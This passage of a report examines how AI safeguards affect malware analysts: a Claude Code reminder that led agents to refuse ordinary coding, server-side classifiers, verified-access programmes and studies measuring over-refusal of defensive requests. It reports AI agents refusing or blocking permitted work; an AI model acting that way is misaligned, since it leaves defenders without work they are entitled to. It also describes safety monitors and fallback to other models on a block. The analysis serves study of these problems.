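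The blog attributes the split between the subagents to the files each had to read first. That is possible, but five runs are too few to establish it, because a model can respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. The blog also argues that Claude Opus 4.7 exposed an old flaw by following instructions more literally than earlier models.

The issue is one user's report, which would be weak evidence alone, but a second user described the same failure in late April in *Regression*, a thread on the discussion site Hacker News. This user was generating code in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. The agent checked each file and confirmed that it was not malware, but then stopped because it took the reminder as a ban on writing code. Anthropic charged for the failed sessions.

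The second account is more informative because it shows that the agent refused even though it had not mistaken harmless code for malware. A better malware detector would therefore not have helped. Neither report shows how common the failure was.

### The fixes and the removal

According to the Hacker News user, Anthropic had addressed the problem after an earlier discussion on the site. The thread's title calls the new refusals a regression.

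Another fix followed within about a week of version 2.1.111. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* lists a correction for subagents that ran on a different model from the main agent and were "incorrectly flagging file reads with a malware warning". This suggests that Claude Code was supposed to attach the reminder only for some models, and that some subagents received it by mistake. If so, the fix changed which subagents got the reminder but not its wording. The fix may not have covered Managed Agents, where the Hacker News user was still having trouble in late April.

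Piebald's list for version 2.1.114, from 17 April, includes the reminder, but its list for version 2.1.186, from 22 June, does not. The lists include text that Claude Code uses only under certain conditions, so by the later version it probably no longer attached the reminder for any model. The lists do not show whether Managed Agents, which Anthropic runs on its own servers, changed at the same time.

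Removing the reminder also removed the explicit permission to analyse malware, which was in the same text as the ban on improving it. Without that permission, analysts have to rely on the model's training and on the cyber instruction's general support for defensive security. Adding a condition to the ban would have stopped the misreading and kept the permission.

Even with a condition, the model would have had to judge every file it read, and commenters on Hacker News objected to this too. One doubted that a model could check each file carefully without at least doubling the processing, and said the checks would fill the session with irrelevant reasoning about malware. Another called the reminder an insurance policy for Anthropic that its users pay for.

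A separate GitHub issue, #17601, supports the complaint about scale. In it, a user reported 10,040 reminders in 32 days, according to rentierdigital.xyz. If all of them had been the malware reminder, they would have added about 870,000 tokens, and a model that misread one in a thousand would have made about ten groundless refusals.

Since 6 November 2026, when a safeguard blocks a subagent, Claude Code has also told the parent agent to retry with a narrower request or inform the user, and not to do the work itself, according to Anthropic's changelog. This makes it less likely that an agent will meet a refusal without anyone finding out, a risk that Campbell and colleagues describe.

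### Fewer prohibitions

In July 2026, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team explained why they had cut the system prompt by 80% for the newest models. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports Shihipar's view that Claude responds very strongly to orders not to do something, and that such an order can confuse it if the user later asks for the opposite. The team now prefers to give the model more context and fewer hard constraints. Wu and Shihipar did not discuss the malware reminder, but it has the flaw Shihipar describes.

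Wu added that some of the old instructions were right only about 90% of the time. Wu argued that because the model receives an instruction every time, the wording should be accurate in every case. Wu tests an instruction by asking how a well-intentioned person could misinterpret it. The reminder fails this test because its literal meaning was wrong for nearly every file it accompanied.

This approach relies on the model's judgement. The team still gives older models the full system prompt, so an agent may treat the same request differently depending on which model is running.

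Ashley (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* that Anthropic shortened Claude Code's instructions with no measurable loss on its internal coding evaluations. But coding evaluations measure whether an agent can do legitimate work, not whether removing a prohibition makes it more willing to improve malware.

Evaluating a text like the reminder requires knowing how many malicious requests it stops that the model would otherwise have accepted, and how many legitimate tasks it disrupts. Either figure alone is misleading, because an agent that refused everything would have a perfect score on malicious requests. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, provide evidence on both by reporting tests of Claude Code on malicious, dual-use and benign tasks with and without the reminder. Even a good average on such a test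 could hide a failure that appears mainly in subagents, or only after several file reads.

### Checking outside the main session

One Hacker News commenter proposed running the malware check and then, if the file was harmless, rewinding the session to the point before the check. This would prevent the refusals in both reports, because the warning and its ban on editing would no longer be in the model's context when it edited the code. The check would still use tokens.

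Claude Code uses a separate model session to review some of the agent's actions. The instructions for this monitor grew from about 6,600 tokens in April 2026 to about 16,700 in June, by Piebald's counts. The monitor checks for instructions that an outsider has planted, actions beyond the agent's task and accidental damage, so it does not replace the malware reminder. But the growth shows that Anthropic was adding built-in safety text to the monitor while removing it elsewhere.

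Instructions anywhere in a harness are a weak barrier against a determined attacker, because Claude Code runs on the user's own computer and other companies' harnesses can use the same models with different instructions. The cyber instruction can guide a model that follows it, including by telling it to give honest analysts the benefit of the doubt. To stop a determined attacker, a provider has to rely on the model's training or on checks on its own servers.

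## Classifiers that block requests, and verified access for defenders

The checks that providers run on their own servers are mostly classifiers. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems that monitor requests to the main model. Users can't edit a classifier as they can a harness's instructions, and they can't discuss a block with it because it takes no part in the conversation. If a classifier keeps blocking an analyst's legitimate work, the analyst can apply for verified access. The provider checks who the analyst is and then loosens the cyber safeguards for that account.

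### What a classifier reads

Classifiers can check the user's request, the model's response, or both. OpenAI says that either one can trigger an extra safety check on some GPT-5.6 models. SC Media reports that Anthropic trained the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, on examples of harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier can also cut off a response while the model is still writing it.

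The user's message is only a small part of a coding agent's request. The request also includes the session so far, so halfway through a job it may contain decompiled malware, C2 addresses and the scripts the agent wrote to unpack the payload. If the classifier evaluates all of this, it could block a step as harmless as writing the summary.

### How it sorts cyber requests

Anthropic has published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart:

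- Prohibited use offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. It includes developing, improving, modifying or debugging malware, packing or obfuscating code to evade detection, and setting up C2 servers. Anthropic intends the classifiers to block all of it.
- High-risk dual use is routine for security professionals but imitates an attack, as penetration testing and exploit development do. Fable 5's classifiers block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".
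- Low-risk dual use tends towards defence, for instance scanning publicly accessible systems or finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to get through but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign use includes malware reverse engineering, threat hunting, log analysis and incident response. Anthropic regards any block here as a probable false positive.

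Most of an analyst's work is therefore benign by Anthropic's definition, but some ordinary steps closely resemble items on the prohibited list. A stand-in C2 server for a closed network is still a C2 server, and getting a damaged sample to run again is debugging malware. The script that Zeltser's agent wrote to assemble a hidden payload could be mistaken for part of a loader.

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, but it prohibits them because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. The list doesn't predict every outcome. Claude Code wrote a C2 server for Hasui and colleagues without interruption, though this may have happened before these classifiers existed.

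Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block more than the definitions require. With what it calls a safety margin, the classifiers block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, such as an analysis step that resembles malware development. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin wider than those of its earlier models.

### What the user sees

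When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's API returns a normal response, marked as a refusal, rather than an error, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A harness that checks only for error codes could therefore mistake a blocked step for a finished one. The response also includes a label for the policy area. The label for malware is "cyber", which also covers exploits and attack tooling. When the main model itself declines, its refusal generally arrives as ordinary text.

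The program can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted substitutes for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Claude Code can make the switch automatically. SecurityWeek reported at Opus 5's release that the older Opus 4.8 took over when Opus 5's classifiers blocked a request.

Switching to a weaker model keeps the session going but may lower the quality of the work. In one of Anthropic's tests of finding and exploiting bugs in open-source software, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets and Opus 4.8 on 38.5%. Malware analysis is different work, so the gap there could be smaller or larger. An analyst who doesn't notice the switch may blame the poorer result on the sample.

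OpenAI's blocks take more forms. Codex may notify the user that a request needs additional safety checks, then either continue the answer after a delay or display a message that the content can't be shown. The user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. In early 2026, Codex could instead reroute a flagged request to the older GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

When OpenAI blocks a request made through its API on cybersecurity grounds, the program that sent it gets an error with the code `cyber_policy`. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* notes that this error can arrive partway through a response for organisations whose data the company does not retain. An agent may then receive only part of a script.

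OpenAI's safeguards can also affect more than the request that triggered them. After an account sends many suspicious requests, the extra checks may run for a while on everything it sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security. On the API, OpenAI can temporarily cut off a whole organisation that hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier. A malware laboratory that sends all its work through one shared connection could lose access for everyone because of one analyst's samples.

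### Blocks on work the model has accepted

The classifier can block an exchange even after the main model has looked at the sample, concluded that the user is analysing it and begun to help. The model decides whether to do the work by weighing the request in context. The classifier separately estimates whether the exchange belongs to a category that the provider wants to stop, and the provider has set it to err on the side of blocking.

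SC Media reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 retains the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic includes the classifiers only in Fable 5. The classifiers can therefore block a request on Fable 5 that Mythos 5 answers, even if Fable 5 would otherwise have answered it too.

A separate classifier can stop an attacker who has gotten the model to help by inventing a research project, because the false story may not affect the classifier. But a true explanation may not affect it either. An analyst who describes the isolated lab and the purpose of the work may get the model to help, but the classifier may still block the exchange because the code in it is malware.

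The main model can also be stricter than the classifier. In August 2026 OpenAI tested how often its models would complete advanced requests such as chaining exploits, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges on a machine. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with the access level that removes the system-level safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

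Loosening the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests because the model still refused them. All the scenarios that OpenAI names are offensive, so the test is weak evidence about malware analysis, which its models have more reason to accept. But it does show that loosening the classifiers for verified defenders doesn't help when the model itself refuses the request. Those defenders also need a different model.

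### Source code, binaries and the general models

Anthropic changed what the classifiers allow with Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model says that anyone may now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the classifiers still block the same search in compiled binaries. Anthropic reasons that developers usually have the source code of the software they are securing, and that people who search a binary are more often attackers who don't have the source. It concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search binaries.

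The change was meant for software developers, and Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to SecurityWeek. In Anthropic's own tests, blocks on source code fell sharply, but blocks on binaries fell only slightly. Opus 5's classifiers still caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's.

Malware analysts gain little from this because a sample usually arrives as a binary. They are not usually looking for vulnerabilities in it, and reverse engineering malware is still benign under Anthropic's categories. But the work resembles vulnerability research, since in both cases the agent decompiles a program and works through its functions. Sometimes the goals also overlap, as when an analyst searches a ransomware binary for a weakness in its encryption that could help recover victims' files.

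The distinction also depends on source code being hard to recover from a binary, and AI is making that easier. Intezer's agents rebuilt the source code of the Turla backdoor. If agents can do the same for commercial software, an attacker could convert the binary to source and then ask for a review of that source. To apply the rule as Anthropic intends, a classifier would have to recognise reconstructed code or detect the conversion earlier in the session.

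For now, users of the general models should expect some interruptions. An October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that all users can review code, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and triage alerts, but that classifiers may interrupt other security work "like malware analysis or exploit validation". This is compatible with the benign label on reverse engineering, because Anthropic doesn't set out to block malware analysis, though it knows that its classifiers sometimes do.

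### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic offers verified access as a remedy through its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has had three tiers since 6 October 2026. The first, Defense Access, covers malware analysis, detection engineering, incident response and vulnerability triage. Red Team Access is for authorised attacks and the development of offensive tools, and an analyst doesn't have to qualify for it to study malware. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

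Individuals and organisations on any paid plan can apply for Defense Access. Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Approval loosens the safeguards on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also has classifiers but is not part of the programme. If an approved analyst's agent passes small jobs to a Haiku subagent, the standard blocks could still apply.

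Anthropic sets conditions for the account as well as the person. An organisation must confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the credentials its programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived API keys will no longer work. These rules help protect approved accounts from theft, since they are more valuable to attackers than ordinary ones.

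Members must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and by default people may review what the automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without data retention.

The limits on client work matter a great deal in this field, since many malware analysts work for companies that investigate other people's infections. Basic approval covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. To work for customers, a company needs separate approval for each service:

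- In a managed service, the company's own staff use Claude and review the results. The customer gets only the finished work, such as a report.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these for Defense Access if data retention is on.
- Anthropic does not yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

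Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the company prefers finished outputs because the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model and can steer it. Someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model. The same reasoning applies to a malware report, though less well to a tool that returns unpacked payloads.

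The definition of internal use doesn't clearly cover independent malware research, because a sample from a public collection is not the researcher's own code or infrastructure. But Anthropic names individual researchers among the people Defense Access is for, so it presumably means to include them.

Anthropic says in the programme's rules that even approved users may be refused or blocked on work that their tier allows. Some of these cases have administrative causes. On the API and on Enterprise plans, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to a workspace or role, and it doesn't carry over from a company account to a personal one. Other cases are classifier errors. In July, Anthropic also wrote in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

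None of this gives a malware analyst permission to improve malware. Under the July rules, approval unlocked only high-risk dual-use work, and prohibited work such as writing ransomware stayed blocked for everyone. The October tiers ban extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent, among other things. Red Team Access now includes developing offensive tools and imitating real attackers, so the detection engineer who wants variants that a rule misses would probably need to belong to an organisation with that tier. Anthropic doesn't list modifying existing malware among the uses that any tier permits.

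### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and made it more widely available than Anthropic made its strongest model. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's new tiers with Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI's top tier at the time included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Its advertised uses included reverse engineering binaries for malware analysis, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

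In May, OpenAI extended this help to its general models. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI promised approved defenders fewer classifier refusals for malware analysis, binary reverse engineering and detection engineering. Safeguards would continue to block credential theft, stealth, persistence and malware deployment. Analysts routinely ask about stealth and persistence because malware samples use them, so the classifier has to distinguish questions about these features from requests to build them.

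In June, OpenAI listed malware analysis under both defensive operations and authorised offensive testing, where it also listed reverse engineering. It assigned defensive operations to the general model with trusted access, and authorised offensive testing to the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Since August the programme has had two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI now lists malware analysis and detection engineering as main uses of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and no longer lists binary reverse engineering separately. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and includes the specialised cyber models.

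What Blue does for an analyst depends on the model. At the end of November 2026 the rules were:

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
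| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. An independent malware analyst can therefore get looser safeguards only on older models and has to use GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard ones, even though OpenAI considers malware analysis a Blue activity. Anthropic, by contrast, includes its current Mythos model in Defense Access for individuals.

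OpenAI's security conditions for individuals are stricter than Anthropic's. It requires a paid plan, identity verification and an approved type of physical security key, and it removes access if the key is no longer registered. Applicants must be at least 18, and the programme is not open in every region. Organisations apply through a separate process, and OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities and intended work.

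Approval doesn't exempt a member from data retention, which OpenAI handles separately. It also doesn't cover work for a member's own customers. Members may not extend Daybreak to third parties or build it into a product, and OpenAI directs companies that want to do either to a partner programme.

Members may use Daybreak only on systems and data that they own, operate or have explicit permission to analyse. This rule suits penetration testing, where a system's owner can give permission, but is harder to apply to malware, whose author won't. Presumably analysts may study a copy on their own isolated machine but may not connect to the criminal's live C2 server.

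Like Anthropic, OpenAI tells approved users to expect some further blocks. It distinguishes system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, from refusals by the model. A common cause of blocks is that Daybreak is off by default in Codex, so a user who forgets to switch it on gets the standard safeguards.

### A small block rate in a long session

A coding agent calls the model many more times than a chat user does, so a block rate that a chat user would hardly notice can disrupt an agent's work. If each call is blocked independently with probability *p*, the chance that a session of *n* calls finishes without a block is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 1% chance per call and 60 calls, this is 0.99^60, or about 55%.

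The 1% rate is illustrative, not measured, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. Zeltser's session took about 30 tool calls, while a session with 300 might have five subagents making 60 calls each.

| Chance of a block per call | 30 calls | 60 calls | 300 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 94% | 74% |
| 1% | 74% | 55% | 5% |
| 5% | 21% | 5% | Almost 0% |

A classifier that wrongly blocks one harmless request in a hundred may look accurate in a test of single requests and still interrupt nearly half of 60-call sessions. A provider would have to reduce the block rate to about one call in 1,170 to give a session of that length a 95% chance of finishing uninterrupted.

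The assumption that a block on one call doesn't affect the chance of a block on the next is almost certainly false. Earlier material stays in the session, so whatever set off the classifier may set it off again. Anthropic advises developers to reset the context after a classifier refusal, which could remove the cause but would also erase the agent's notes on the sample. OpenAI's account-wide checks also link calls, since several suspicious requests bring closer scrutiny of later ones.

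If blocks cluster in certain sessions, more sessions finish without one. Suppose nine sessions in ten never trigger the classifier, and in the tenth every call has a 10% chance of a block. The average is still 1% per call, but about 90% of 60-call sessions would finish uninterrupted. The rest would average six blocks each, and hardly any would finish without one. The analysts affected would be those whose samples look the most dangerous.

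The chance of a block probably also changes during a session, because triage produces hashes and file types, while later steps produce readable malicious code and perhaps the address of a C2 server. Blocks may therefore be most likely after the agent has done most of the work. But an interruption needn't end the job if a weaker model can take over or the analyst can do the step by hand.

### For and against identity checks

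To justify verified access, OpenAI pointed out when it launched the programme that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could lead to a patch or to a break-in. Rules that guard against break-ins also get in the way of honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates on the leading models by August.

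Verifying a user's identity gives the provider evidence that can't be found in the request itself. A false identity takes more effort to create than a cover story, and the provider can revoke its access. Verification also lets the provider keep strict classifiers for the general public without applying them to every professional.

Verified access doesn't show that a particular request is legitimate. An approved analyst, or someone who stole the analyst's account, could misuse the access. Both programmes therefore combine identity checks with account security and monitoring, and neither removes every safeguard after approval.

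One objection is that two days, though quick for an application, is slow during a ransomware attack. A security company can apply in advance, so the wait matters little. A hospital or small business that has never handled malware is less likely to have applied, and may discover the classifier during an emergency. Red Team Access has a target of two weeks, and Anthropic was taking longer than that because of high demand.

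Exclusion is more serious because the analyst often can't do anything about it. OpenAI leaves out some regions entirely. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. There are reasons for these rules, but they can shut out a capable defender who has done nothing wrong.

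People can also lose access by mistake. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a Trusted Access thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes losing Daybreak Blue to a technical fault after having it for more than a month. The user says they had to verify again and were then found ineligible. OpenAI has acknowledged and apologised for a fault in its verification process that removed access from some individual accounts. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so someone who is wrongly rejected has little basis for an appeal.

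Verified access also requires applicants to give up some privacy. They hand over identity documents, and in most cases the provider keeps a record of their work. OpenAI has warned that its more permissive models may be incompatible with zero data retention, especially when customers reach them through another company's platform, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Providers have a reasonable argument for keeping records, because they can't detect misuse without seeing how customers use the models.

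A malware analyst's data, however, may belong to someone else. A sample from a targeted attack can contain the victim's name, internal addresses or stolen passwords, and an incident responder may have promised to keep these confidential. Without an exemption from data retention, the responder may have to remove the victim's details before using the agent, or run an open-weight model locally.

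## How often defensive requests are refused, and what triggers it

Early tests of refusals in security work mostly measured whether models refused malicious requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen sets of malicious coding requests from 2023 to 2025. On one of them, RMCBench, eleven models together refused only 28.71% of the requests. A test with only malicious requests can't detect over-refusal. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) added harmless requests that look alarming and measured each model's false refusal rate, the share of these requests it refused. Several models stayed below 15%, but Code Llama 70B refused 70%.

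General safety tests now also score models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that does this, though it is not specific to security.

### Requests from a student contest

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, by Campbell and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, covers 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each conversation consists of one request and one reply. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which all date from 2024, so their refusal rates are no guide to what an analyst would meet today. Campbell and colleagues' explanation for the refusals could still apply to newer models, if it is right.

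Together the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues don't state whether every model received the same requests, so the requests may account for some of the difference. The rates varied even more by task and wording:

| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
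| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With an offensive term | 30.5% |
| Without an offensive term | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |

Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models judged requests by their resemblance to harmful ones and not by the user's intent.

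### Offensive vocabulary accounts for few of the refusals

A program labelled a request as offensive if it contained any of eleven words, such as "exploit" or "payload". The models refused these requests 2.72 times as often as the others. Campbell and colleagues don't report how many there were, but the published rates imply it. If *p* is the share of requests with an offensive term, then:

30.5*p* + 11.2(1 − *p*) = 12.2

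This gives *p* = 1.0 / 19.3, or about 5%, so only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of the words. The models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 refusals, seven in eight, were of requests with none of the words. If the words had made no difference, the overall refusal rate would have been 11.2% instead of 12.2%.

The words may still have mattered a great deal in the few requests that contained them, but the comparison can't establish that. Campbell and colleagues did not match the requests in pairs, although they describe the others as "semantically equivalent". A student who mentions a payload may be asking for something riskier. One request in the paper is for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, which a model might reasonably refuse in any wording. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would have to vary it while keeping the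 task the same, as Segal and colleagues did with their two requests about a cloud account.

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each one by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. A classifier that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's wording and meaning, scored 0.827, while one that used only offensive terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.572. The researchers infer that refusals depend on how close a request's meaning is to harmful content, rather than on particular words.

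The low score for keywords is weaker evidence than it seems, because a word that appears in 5% of requests can't help classify the other 95%. By the arithmetic above, offensive terms appeared in about 12% of refused requests and 4% of accepted ones. A classifier that used only those terms would score about 0.5 + (0.12 − 0.04)/2 = 0.54, even if each term strongly encouraged refusal.

The high score for embeddings shows that the refused requests resembled one another. Refusals made up 32.7% of the ten nearest neighbours of refused requests, compared with 12.3% of those of accepted requests. But embeddings combine topic, vocabulary and style, so the score doesn't show which of these triggered the refusals.

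### How solid the malware figure is

The paper doesn't give the number of requests in each task category either. The 34.3% refusal rate for malware requests could be 12 refusals in 35 requests or 120 in 350. The 43.8% rate for system hardening, which is surprising for a plainly defensive task, could be as few as 7 refusals in 16 requests.

The prediction scores suggest that the categories with high refusal rates are small. A classifier given only the task category scored 0.569, barely better than guessing. If there had been 350 malware requests, that category alone would have produced a score of about 0.65. The malware figure is therefore probably based on fewer than 200 requests, perhaps only a few dozen.

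The malware analysis category is also broader than its name suggests. The program assigned a request to it if the request contained any of several strings of letters, including "virus" and "ransomware", so a request for help installing antivirus software would have counted as malware analysis.

A separate program classified replies as refusals if they contained any of a short list of phrases. Some of the phrases are clear denials, but the list also includes "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file might well contain. This probably inflated the refusal rate for malware analysis more than the rates for other tasks.

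The paper counts degraded answers as refusals, but the list has no phrases that would reliably catch them. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the study, Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and adds that degraded answers would raise the figure. That description fits the list better than the paper's own does.

To check the program that detects refusals, three members of the team labelled 200 replies by hand. They found refusals in 35.0% of them, while the program flagged 50.0%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their published rates upper bounds.

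The program flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so a random sample of 200 replies would have contained about 24 flagged ones. This sample contained 100, so the team must have chosen one with many more refusals than the full set. The program and the people agreed on 80% of the sample, which leaves 40 disagreements. Given the totals, the program must have flagged 35 replies wrongly and missed 5 real refusals.

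If the same error rates held in the full set, about 65% of the 291 flagged replies (189) would be real refusals, and about 5% of the other 2,099 (105) would be refusals the program missed. The total would be 294 refusals, or 12.3% of all replies, which is almost exactly the published rate. This estimate is rough because the number of missed refusals depends on only five replies, but the true rate could be higher than the published one as easily as lower.

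### Reverse engineering with newer models

Studies from 2026 test much newer models as agents with tools. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, had agents reverse-engineer 262 compiled programs. The team built these from 19 private originals, written from scratch so that no model could recognise them from its training data. The programs were of five kinds, including 64 files of synthetic malware that imitate malicious behaviour without doing real harm. For each malware file, the agent had to work out what the malware had changed on a machine and undo it without damaging the user's own data.

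GPT-6 Astra was the most capable model in the public test, but with its normal safeguards on, the team could grade the results of only 181 of its 262 runs. Spence and colleagues attribute this to frequent refusals on cyber safety grounds. The model fully solved 149 programs, which is 82% of the graded runs but only 57% of all runs. The 82% figure alone would give too high an estimate of how useful the model is to someone with a program to analyse.

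Most of Astra's missing results came from games rather than malware. The team could not grade any of its runs on the 64 game files or the 6 firmware files, which account for 70 of the 81 missing results. At most 11 malware runs can therefore be missing, so Astra completed at least 53 of the 64, with an average score of 5.72 out of 6. The missing firmware results are less surprising than the missing game results, because the firmware tasks required the agent to take control of a locked device, as an attacker might, while the game tasks only required it to find hidden features.

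Spence and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but it may have arisen because the malware task had an obviously defensive goal, removing an infection. If so, an analyst who asked only for an explanation of the same files might have been refused more often. The other models had fewer results missing on safety grounds, or none. Claude Fable 5.1 lacked 39 results, GPT-5.6 Sol lacked 8 and Claude Opus 5 lacked 6, and some of these may have been technical failures.

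### Investigating an attack and finding flaws

Agents rarely refuse to investigate an attack using a company's logs. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents 31 questions about a website defacement and a ransomware infection, using records from a public training exercise. Each agent attempted every question three times, for 93 runs per agent. Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2, while the GPT and DeepSeek models tested never refused.

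The agents refused far more often when the team gave them 39 puzzles from hacking contests, again three times each. Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. The safeguards evidently distinguished investigations from attacks, at least in clear cases. But the investigations mostly involved searching logs, the one task that models never refused in Campbell and colleagues' study, and unpacking the ransomware would have been a harder test.

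Sol solved 87.2% of the puzzles after the team's account passed OpenAI's identity check, up from 9.4% before. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the runs, and Sol's score on the investigation fell over the same period. The result still suggests that verified access can remove many refusals, although OpenAI's test found almost no effect on more advanced offensive requests.

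*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 programs with known security flaws. Each program was the subject of three separate requests: find and explain a flaw, demonstrate it, and write a working exploit. Security experts rated how much work an attacker would still have to do after each demonstration. The team treated all 430 requests for explanations and the 157 least dangerous requests for demonstrations as safe, 587 in total.

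Five of the seven closed models refused every demonstration and every exploit, and they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests. The latter rates depend largely on which requests the team classified as safe. A model that explained every flaw and refused everything else would refuse 27% of those requests, and some providers might consider that a sensible policy.

The explanation requests are closer to an analyst's work, because the agent only has to read unfamiliar code and describe what is wrong with it. GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of these 430 requests. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with 37.6% of the safe requests, or about 221, all of them explanations, so it must have refused about 209 explanations, nearly half. A user might still have received an answer in many of these cases, because Saebo and colleagues stopped the run and recorded a refusal whenever Anthropic's system switched to an older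 model.

The study also identifies which part of the product refused. In the closed models, the provider's filters produced 5,586 of 5,614 refusals (99.5%), including automatic switches to another model, and the models themselves produced the other 28. This is a strong reason not to apply the 2024 findings to current products, because Campbell and colleagues were trying to explain what models had learned from training, whereas a separate classifier may now produce most of the refusals an analyst sees. Saebo and colleagues ran each request only once and did not test malware analysis, so their rates may not carry over to it.

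### Does it help to explain the purpose?

Analysts who meet a refusal often explain who they are and why they need help. In the student contest, requests with a claim of authorisation were refused more often (21.8%) than those without one (11.6%). Requests that combined a claim with an offensive term had the highest refusal rate, 50.0%, but that figure is nearly worthless as evidence because the published rates imply that it comes from about ten requests.

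Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authorisation may confirm to the model that a request is sensitive, or may resemble the false claims that attackers make. Alternatively, students may have been more likely to claim authorisation when they asked for something questionable, in which case the claims would correlate with refusals without causing them.

The team's rewording test comes closest to separating these explanations. When a language model removed the claims from the requests but kept the technical content, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. About 130 requests contained a claim, by the same arithmetic used for offensive terms, so the drop is about eleven refusals.

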